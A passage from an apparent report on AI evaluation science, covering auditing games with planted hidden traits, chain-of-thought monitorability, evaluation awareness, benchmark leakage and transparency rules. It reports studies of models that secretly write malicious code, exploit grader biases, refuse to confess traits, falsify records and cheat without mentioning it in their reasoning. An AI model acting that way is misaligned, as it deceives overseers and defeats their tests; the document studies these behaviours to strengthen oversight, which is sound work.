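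Here h(ℓ, t) is the model's list of numbers at layer ℓ for position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is its list at the last layer for the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. The researchers average it over many positions and 1,000 prompts to capture what a pattern generally makes the model say, not just its effect in one text. To read a layer, they multiply its list of numbers by J and look up the words with the highest scores.

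The lens sometimes shows revealing words, such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that had learned in training to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it.

Words like these could still be a by-product that plays no part in the model's behaviour, so the researchers altered the patterns that the lens picks out. Anthropic reports that when they stopped Claude from using these patterns, it still interacted normally but lost its more complex abilities. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new patterns largely undid the improvement. These experiments are much better evidence that the patterns affect behaviour than the words alone. But the lens can identify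 only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Two models with planted misbehaviour are also too few to estimate how often it would detect a real case.

Other researchers have tried to turn such tests into benchmarks. *MIB* (2025) compares methods for finding mechanisms. Its results support attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They are less favourable to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a model's activity into features that people can try to name. When researchers already knew which variable a model was using, these features did not represent it particularly well.

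*SAEBench* (2025) uses eight groups of measures to evaluate just one method, sparse autoencoders. These include how easily a language model can describe the features and whether removing some of them removes specific knowledge from a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so there may be no single correct set of features to score against.

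### Planting a hidden trait

An explanation method is useful to a safety team if it helps the team find something wrong with a model. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden trait, and another group, which doesn't know the trait, tries to discover it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated this game. They gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 traits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each trait by training on either conversations that showed it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

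The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each audit, it questioned a model, could use one extra tool, and finished with ten guesses. A language model judged the audit a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
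| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the investigator chooses the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: altering the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The text completion, user sampling and prefilling figures come from versions in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without this help, all three tools did about as well as ordinary chat.

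User sampling worked especially well on a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

Tools that look inside the model were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more robustly against confessing, they lowered it by three to four points. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. In other cases the tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. A sparse autoencoder picked up features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking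 general questions about puzzles and code.

These results are a useful check on claims about explanation tools, since a tool can produce accurate descriptions that don't help an investigator reach the right conclusion. However, they may overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one trait may leave traces that are easier to find than a fault that emerged during normal training. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses, and every model has a planted trait, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a planted trait in a model without one.

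Publishing the benchmark could also let an investigator learn the list of traits during training. Each of the 14 traits appears in four models, so an investigator that knew the list could name ten traits without asking any questions and succeed on 10/14, or 71%, of the models, which is more than any tool in the table. A shared version would need private traits that change regularly.

Human auditing games avoid some of these problems but are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. In a 2025 Anthropic game, three of four teams found a hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 30% to 95%.

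### Whether explainability is ready for a shared benchmark

Someone who wanted developers to adopt a common explainability benchmark now could argue from four premises:

- Researchers agree on what to measure.
- Testers know the right answers.
- They can get the same access to every developer's model.
- The test works on models with different architectures.

Researchers don't agree on what to measure, even within monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a different measure from OpenAI's. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the output (coverage). Several frontier models did well. But the chatbot's advice about the sore knee is clear and leads logically to its conclusion, so it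 could get top marks for both while failing a hint test. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests of models that try to evade monitoring, so the two approaches don't conflict, but they would rank models differently under the same name, "monitorability".

When testers insert a hint in a prompt or plant a trait in a model, they know it is there and can check the model's explanation against it. This is easier to defend than asking people whether an explanation seems right. With hints, though, testers know the effect over many runs but can't be sure what caused any single answer. They also know only about the causes they planted.

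Access to models' reasoning and internals is unequal. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra, it had to compare it with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see Sol's chain of thought. The AI Security Institute received summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of these were missing on long cyber tasks. Tests that alter a model's internals need even more access, which outsiders normally have only for open-weight models.

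Differences in architecture may become the hardest problem. Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly worried other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the rise in Astra's controllability. But a test that relies on the chain of thought can't assess reasoning that stays inside the network. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls for research into how much such designs reduce monitorability. It also distinguishes models that have to write their reasoning down from those that only tend to, because the latter could stop.

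The argument is therefore much stronger for a narrow benchmark that tests whether a monitor can detect specified behaviour from the chain of thought, in models that write one, than for explainability as a whole, where it fails. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of its monitorability datasets and its scoring code so that other developers could report the same measure. Developers could run these tests on their own models without giving outsiders the raw reasoning, provided they all used the same monitor, reported scores at matched lengths and published how often the chain of thought was empty. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard.

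### Whether scoring the reasoning would spoil it

A common objection is that developers who compete on such a benchmark will train their models to write reasoning that looks good. Suppose a company penalises a coding model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn. The model would then be more dangerous, because its chain of thought would no longer reveal the cheating.

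The usual reply is that developers can measure the reasoning without training on it. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to do this, at least by avoiding strong, direct training pressure on the reasoning. Scoring with g-mean² also helps, because a model that cheats and writes innocent-looking reasoning gets a lower score when the monitor misses the cheating. The same model could score higher on legibility, so a benchmark based on legibility alone would be much easier to game.

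A company can put some pressure on a model's reasoning without grading it in training, for example by training ten versions of the model and releasing the one with the best monitorability score. That version might be easier to monitor in general, or only on the kinds of question in the benchmark. Keeping some of the questions private and replacing them regularly would make the second outcome less likely.

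Avoiding direct grading of a model's chain of thought doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's control over it grew during training. Chen and colleagues earlier found that when training rewarded only the final answer, models learned to exploit hints and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If monitorability can fall this far without a benchmark, refusing to measure it would mainly keep people from noticing the decline.

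## Validity: whether a test score predicts behaviour in use

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. Developers can design a test well, score it fairly and publish comparable results, yet still learn little about how the model will behave in use. External validity is separate from construct validity because a test can measure the right property and still produce a result that holds only during the test.

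In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether some of the company's own tests predict how its models behave in use. They measured how often GPT-5 models produced several kinds of banned content in ChatGPT. In 13 cases, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. One of OpenAI's standard safety tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about what chance would give.

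The researchers did much better with a method they call deployment simulation. They took ordinary conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The banned content in these replies predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes.

Thirteen cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and OpenAI designed the difficult prompts to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. The simulation also made some large errors. For example, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, its predictions were not clearly more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

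### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse. Testers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and look for it by asking the model directly, reading its reasoning or examining its internal activity.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. One of their questions was whether the person seemed to already know what a good answer would look like. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

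These scores depend heavily on the method. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a benchmark that took most of its real conversations from that model would make every model look more aware. Asking every model the same five questions, instead of the best questions for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than the difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study.

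Asking a model whether it is being tested shows only what it can recognise when prompted. Testers search its chain of thought to find out whether it thinks of tests unprompted. OpenAI did this during the training of its o3 model and first published figures in September 2025. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage that rewarded it for solving difficult tasks, before any safety training. OpenAI had not trained o3 on alignment tests, so the model had not learned to recognise them through practice. Its behaviour did not reliably improve, since its rate of misconduct stayed high or rose in many of the tests.

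Later models vary in how often they mention being tested. Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of those from a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the test so often.

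### Why silence proves little

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a fall from 43% to 16% may not be progress. Williams and colleagues compared three measures for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the original reasoning for statements about alignment tests and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

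| Setting | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

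GPT-5.2 could identify every SWE-bench task as a test, but its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. That alone isn't suspicious, because SWE-bench tests programming. However, GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in 29% of these tasks, which a tester who counted only explicit statements about alignment tests would have missed.

Heidari and colleagues recorded how the internal activity of six open-weight models changed when a prompt introduced the other party as an AI evaluator instead of a real user, then looked for the same pattern while the models read other prompts. In at least one layer of every model, the pattern separated test questions from real conversations reasonably well. However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers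 did. The weak relationship is not very surprising with so few remarks to predict, and the pattern may partly reflect the style of test questions. Still, these results don't justify treating a model as unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one.

Anthropic used both methods on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, 6.5% of its turns in a set of behavioural tests contained only internal signs of awareness, 0.8% contained only a remark, and 0.3% contained both. Remarks therefore appeared in only about 4% of the turns with clear internal signs. The internal method missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which Mythos Preview mentioned a test, so neither method is a reliable check on the other. Anthropic describes awareness in the later Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

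Training can make the problem harder to detect. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of its training and its release, metagaming (reasoning about graders) fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had started behaving well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

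Researchers can also suppress the internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested and see whether behaviour changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Normal tests may therefore make the model look slightly safer than it is. Alternatively, the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

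The most promising remedy is to build tests from real conversations, since GPT-5.2 flagged simulated and real use about equally often. This is harder for agents, because testers also have to imitate the files and services an agent uses. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate them for coding agents inside OpenAI. At first, a third model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had the original code, the original conversation and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

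Tests built from each company's own user conversations are poor for comparing developers, because the companies have different users and keep the conversations private. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Every developer could use the same WildChat conversations each year, but they would look less and less like current use.

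### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of how well models can program. OpenAI abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), partly because the problems and their solutions had increasingly leaked into training data.

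Many of the problems were also faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had checks that rejected working solutions. If a model could pass them only by knowing the expected solution, a model that had never seen the solutions could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so faulty problems may have accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%. A model that scored 90% would most likely have remembered the answers, even though its score would have looked like a breakthrough.

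The real limit is less exact because a model can sometimes pass a faulty check by luck. The audit also covered only problems that models often failed, so it probably missed most checks that accept wrong solutions, since those make problems easier to pass.

OpenAI recommended switching to the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Private questions that change regularly would protect better against leaks, but each new set may be harder or easier than the last. Developers can also see private questions that testers send through the developer's own service, unless the two sides agree that the developer won't keep them.

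Repairing a benchmark changes its scores too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark as "Flawed" and uses only the 484 of its 500 problems that Epoch could validate on its own systems. A model that solves 400 of the 500 problems and fails all 16 that Epoch leaves out would score 82.6% instead of 80% without any improvement in the model. Epoch also made a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so scores from January and March may differ for that reason alone.

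To keep track of such changes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering test versions as software companies do. After version 1.0.0, a redesign would be numbered 2.0.0, an addition 1.1.0, and a bug fix 1.0.1. These numbers are useful, but they are a poor guide to how much a change affects scores. Repairing the 82 faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified would count as a bug fix, but could raise a model's score by up to 16 points. The publisher should therefore also run a few models on both versions and report the difference in scores.

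Testers can catch some leaks by reviewing transcripts. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and later corrected the published scores when a better review process found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. For a single agent, Anthropic found three such answers and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it found 11, blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points.

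These corrections are tiny, but review methods will keep improving, so a model from 2027 could look worse than one from 2026 just because its testers caught more of its shortcuts. Reviewing the old transcripts with the new method would prevent this.

### How quickly a benchmark ages

Even a sound, private benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they solve nearly all of it. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% about 14 months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

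The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. The original had 50 problems, while the version that GPT-6 Astra nearly completed in September 2026 had 43. Epoch had corrected Tier 4 in June, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all levels of FrontierMath. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would have meant only about 9% on the others. The corrections can therefore explain only a small part of the increase, and the rest presumably comes from better models and better use of them.

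A rough calculation shows how short a benchmark's useful life can be. Suppose the best score, p, follows a logistic curve, so that ln(p/(1 − p)) rises by the same amount every month. If p goes from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, that amount is about 0.47. At that rate, going from 10% to 90%, a rise of 4.4 in ln(p/(1 − p)), would take about nine months. A standards body that adopted such a benchmark in January 2027, with the best model at 10%, could find it nearly solved by October.

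Scores on other benchmarks may rise more slowly, and real progress is less smooth than this curve. A nearly solved benchmark still has some uses, such as showing that a cheaper model has caught up with last year's leading models.

Testers can delay saturation by including problems far beyond current models. But such problems are expensive to write, and mistakes in them are hard to find because few people can check the answers. Testers can instead publish harder versions regularly, but this makes scores from different years difficult to compare.

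### Answering questions and doing the work

A model can also answer questions about a task very well without being much help to someone carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. For eight weeks, everyone worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

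The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so this result suggests those benchmarks overstate how much the models help novices.

The trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

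Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better in four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages, more of them reached the stage than people without AI. An analysis that combined all the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

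The researchers suggest two main reasons for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also not have used the models fully, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

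The trial ran between June and August 2025 with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with those newer models. The researchers also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Field studies like this one address the gap most directly, but comparing models this way takes many participants and a lot of time. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Comparing six developers' models with the internet alone would take over 2,200 novices, and some of the models would be out of date before the results appeared. Repeating the trial every year wouldn't isolate changes in the models, because the public is also getting better at using AI. Measuring how far people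 get, instead of whether they finish, would reduce the number of participants needed.

### A stable test or a fresh one

A standards body that never changes its benchmark can put every score on one chart, but leaked questions and saturation will gradually change what those scores mean. If it keeps replacing the questions, each score will be more trustworthy when published but harder to compare with earlier ones. For example, if model A scores 60% on the first version and model B scores 55% on the second a year later, B may be worse or the second version may be harder.

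One possible solution is to use anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions. If A gets 60% of 40 anchors right and B gets 80%, B did better on identical questions, so its lower overall score probably reflects a harder test. But with only 40 anchors, the margin of error on this 20-point difference is also about 20 points. With 200 anchors it would be about nine points, but errors build up from version to version, and after four such links the margin would be about 18 points.

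Anchors are also the questions most likely to leak, because they stay in use longest. In this example, B answered eight more anchors correctly than A. If B had seen those eight in training, its entire advantage would come from memory, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the new version was harder. Models will also eventually solve all the old anchors, which will then be useless for measuring further progress.

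Anchors work even less well for safeguard tests. Once developers know about an attack, they can train their models to resist it. If the anchors were old attacks, every new model would look safer, including one that was just as vulnerable to new attacks.

Unlike exam boards, testers of AI models can give a new version of a test to the models that took the old one. If A scores 45% on the second version, B's 55% is clearly better, and no anchors are needed. Developers withdraw old models, so at least some of these older reference models should be open-weight, because anyone can keep a copy. A copy saved before the new questions existed can't have memorised them. But a reference model that scores close to zero on the new version gives little information about how hard that version is, so testers would need to add a stronger model every year or so.

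Anchors would still be useful for detecting leaks. If an old reference model scores equally well on the anchors and the new questions, but a new model scores much higher on the anchors, the new model's training data probably included some of them.

Anchors and reference models would not improve external validity, because they link one version of a test to another and not to real use. If models recognise both versions as tests, the scores could be perfectly comparable and still misrepresent how the models behave in use. To find out whether scores predict that behaviour, developers would have to publish predictions before each release, as Williams and colleagues propose, and then report what the model did. Those reports would be easier to compare if developers agreed on how to count each kind of misbehaviour, even if they never used the same test questions.

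## Transparency reports

Outsiders usually rely on a developer's transparency report to learn how it tested a frontier model. Companies also call these reports system cards, model cards or model reports. A good report gives readers enough context to interpret each result and enough detail for another laboratory to reproduce it.

Suppose a developer discloses that its model answered 80% of the questions in a chemistry test correctly. To interpret this result, readers need to know what the questions cover, how well chemists do on them and what score would be worrying. To reproduce it, another laboratory needs the questions, the exact version of the model, the settings and the scoring code. A developer could publish the questions and code without explaining why the score matters, but if it explains the score and keeps the questions private, outsiders have to take the number on trust.

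### What laws and codes require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyber attacks and loss of control. They can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice or by using another suitable method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer that has signed must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. Among other things, the report has to contain:

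- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it has allowed, and when this reasoning would no longer hold
- all evaluation results that help to explain the risks, with the methods, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability
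- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using one

Asking for all relevant results prevents a developer from running ten tests and reporting only the six that went well. The random samples stop it from choosing flattering transcripts, but five can easily miss scoring errors. If the scoring software misscored 10% of a test's transcripts, five random ones would include no errors 59% of the time (0.9^5). The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask for more.

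The code also requires evaluations to have internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity and reproducibility. A developer might show internal validity by using large enough samples and keeping test data out of training. It might show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use, and reproducibility by having outsiders repeat the test or by giving the AI Office the data and code securely. These are only examples, so two developers could meet the standard in quite different ways.

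Developers do not have to publish most of this detail. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The developer publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information from it. A regulator may therefore be able to interpret and reproduce a result that the public can read only as a short description.

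Developers have to update the report when something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, such as a major incident, new tools for the model or a better testing method. For their most capable models, they usually have to update it at least every six months. Under the code, they are also expected to report changes that make safeguards harder to assess, such as a less legible chain of thought. The decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for Astra would presumably count.

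The code is voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some dealt with safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the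 Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

In the United States, the main state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the EU code, both cover models that companies use only internally. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* explains that developers must plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. A report due only at release can come too late. For example, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

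The Hiroshima Process reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, is voluntary. Companies describe how they manage risks, and readers can compare their answers.

| Instrument | What the developer reports | When | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Reasons for accepting the risk, test results, methods, samples, safeguards and outside reports | Before release, after major changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | None under the code itself |
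| EU AI Act, information requests | Documents and other evidence of compliance | When the Commission asks | The Commission | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use | With each new frontier model, and regularly for internal use | The public, or a state emergency office for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
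| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and reports broadly similar to California's | From 1 January 2027 | The public and the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Hiroshima Process framework | Answers about how the company manages risks | When the company chooses | The public | None |

None of these instruments appears to prescribe a common format for reporting any test result. Two developers could comply with all of them and still describe the same benchmark so differently that nobody could compare their scores.

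### Rewriting a bare claim

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting individual results from benchmarks that test a model's chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point if it meets only a stated minimum. The information has to be in the report itself, because readers may miss details that the developer put in another paper.

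The meaning of the claim "the model scored 80% on a safety test" depends on what the test measured. If it measured how often the model refuses dangerous requests, the model answered a fifth of them. If it measured whether the model can rescue a failed virology experiment, the high score is a cause for concern. The table rewrites the claim as a complete entry for an imaginary benchmark of the second type, called LabFix.

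| STREAM category | What it asks for | Entry for LabFix |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, and an example question | LabFix tests whether the model could help a novice with little money fix failed virology experiments. Before testing, the developer decided that a score below 50% would be strong evidence that it could not, and that a higher score would call for more tests. An annex contains one redacted question and answer. |
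| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who checked them, and how graders scored the answers | Six virologists wrote 250 questions with five options each, and two others checked the answers. Software compares the chosen letter with the correct one. Refusals count as wrong. |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Model X, version of 3 November 2026, without refusal training or filters, at high reasoning effort and without internet access. The developer chose the best of 20 prompts on 50 other questions. |
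| Performance | Average results, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | 200 of 250 correct in one run (80%, with a 95% interval of 75–84%). With the public product's safeguards on, 30 correct (12%). |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they worked and how they scored | Twenty virologists with internet access answered 50 questions each and averaged 62%. |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, a forecast, the time for review, and disagreements | The test does not rule out dangerous help. A trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it would change this conclusion. The developer expects its next model to score about 85%. Staff had 12 days to review the results before release. One outside reviewer thought the questions were too easy. |

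In the complete entry, the model did better than the virologists, and its developer is relying on safeguards to keep that ability from the public. With those safeguards, the model scored 12%, below the 20% expected from guessing, because it refused so many questions. A developer that published only the 12% could truthfully claim that its model did worse than chance, which might reassure readers even though someone who got past the safeguards would have a very capable assistant.

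McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. If every LabFix question concerned a technique that no attacker needs, a careful developer could disclose this and still get full marks. A low score also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous.

STREAM's first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, which need other details, such as how attack success rates are counted. Its designers expect the approach to extend fairly easily to benchmarks on cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. They tried to keep the burden on companies low, and in the examples they wrote themselves, many criteria took only a few sentences to meet.

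### Records that software can read

A prose report works well for studying one model, but comparing thousands of results requires records that software can search. Developers and researchers save results in dozens of incompatible formats. Published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model, include both 63.7 and 48.8. The testers used different harnesses, but a table of scores would not show this.

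Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose one format for all such results. Each record describes a single evaluation run in five blocks:

- The source block states who ran the evaluation and whether the result comes directly from a run or from a paper or leaderboard. A separate field distinguishes developers from independent testers.
- The model block identifies the model and the service or software that ran it.
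- The configuration block gives settings such as temperature. If nobody knows a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of assuming a default.
- The results block gives each score, its possible range, whether lower is better, and any margin of error.
- An optional file contains the individual prompts, answers and scores, including an agent's use of tools.

With the optional file, readers can compare two models question by question and rescore old answers.

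The field showing whether a lower score is better prevents some misunderstandings, since 0.31 is a good score for toxic language but a poor one for correct programs. It wouldn't be enough to interpret a score of 80% on LabFix, where a higher score means the model is both more capable and more dangerous. The five blocks have no obvious place for the threat that motivates a test or the score that would rule that threat out, so a record of this kind would complement a STREAM entry rather than replace it.

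Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. Nobody can alter a record once it is in the database, so contributors correct errors in separate entries. Both LLaMA scores stay in the database with their different sources. By early May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results.

*Evaluation Cards* combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks. It shows researchers which settings are missing and gives officials a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

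### What audits of disclosure find

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three researchers discussed the differences. They also invited the companies to dispute the grades.

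Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were only partly satisfied, and seven were not satisfied by any. Those seven included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what evidence would disprove the conclusion. The best-documented test in each report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

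All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. Google published confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by including both.

OpenAI's results on this test also show how a missing explanation can mislead. OpenAI used questions with one correct option, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which made the newer model look no better. SecureBio, which created the test, later required both models to pick every correct option, and on this harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report, but it could have warned that the easier version might not distinguish the two models.

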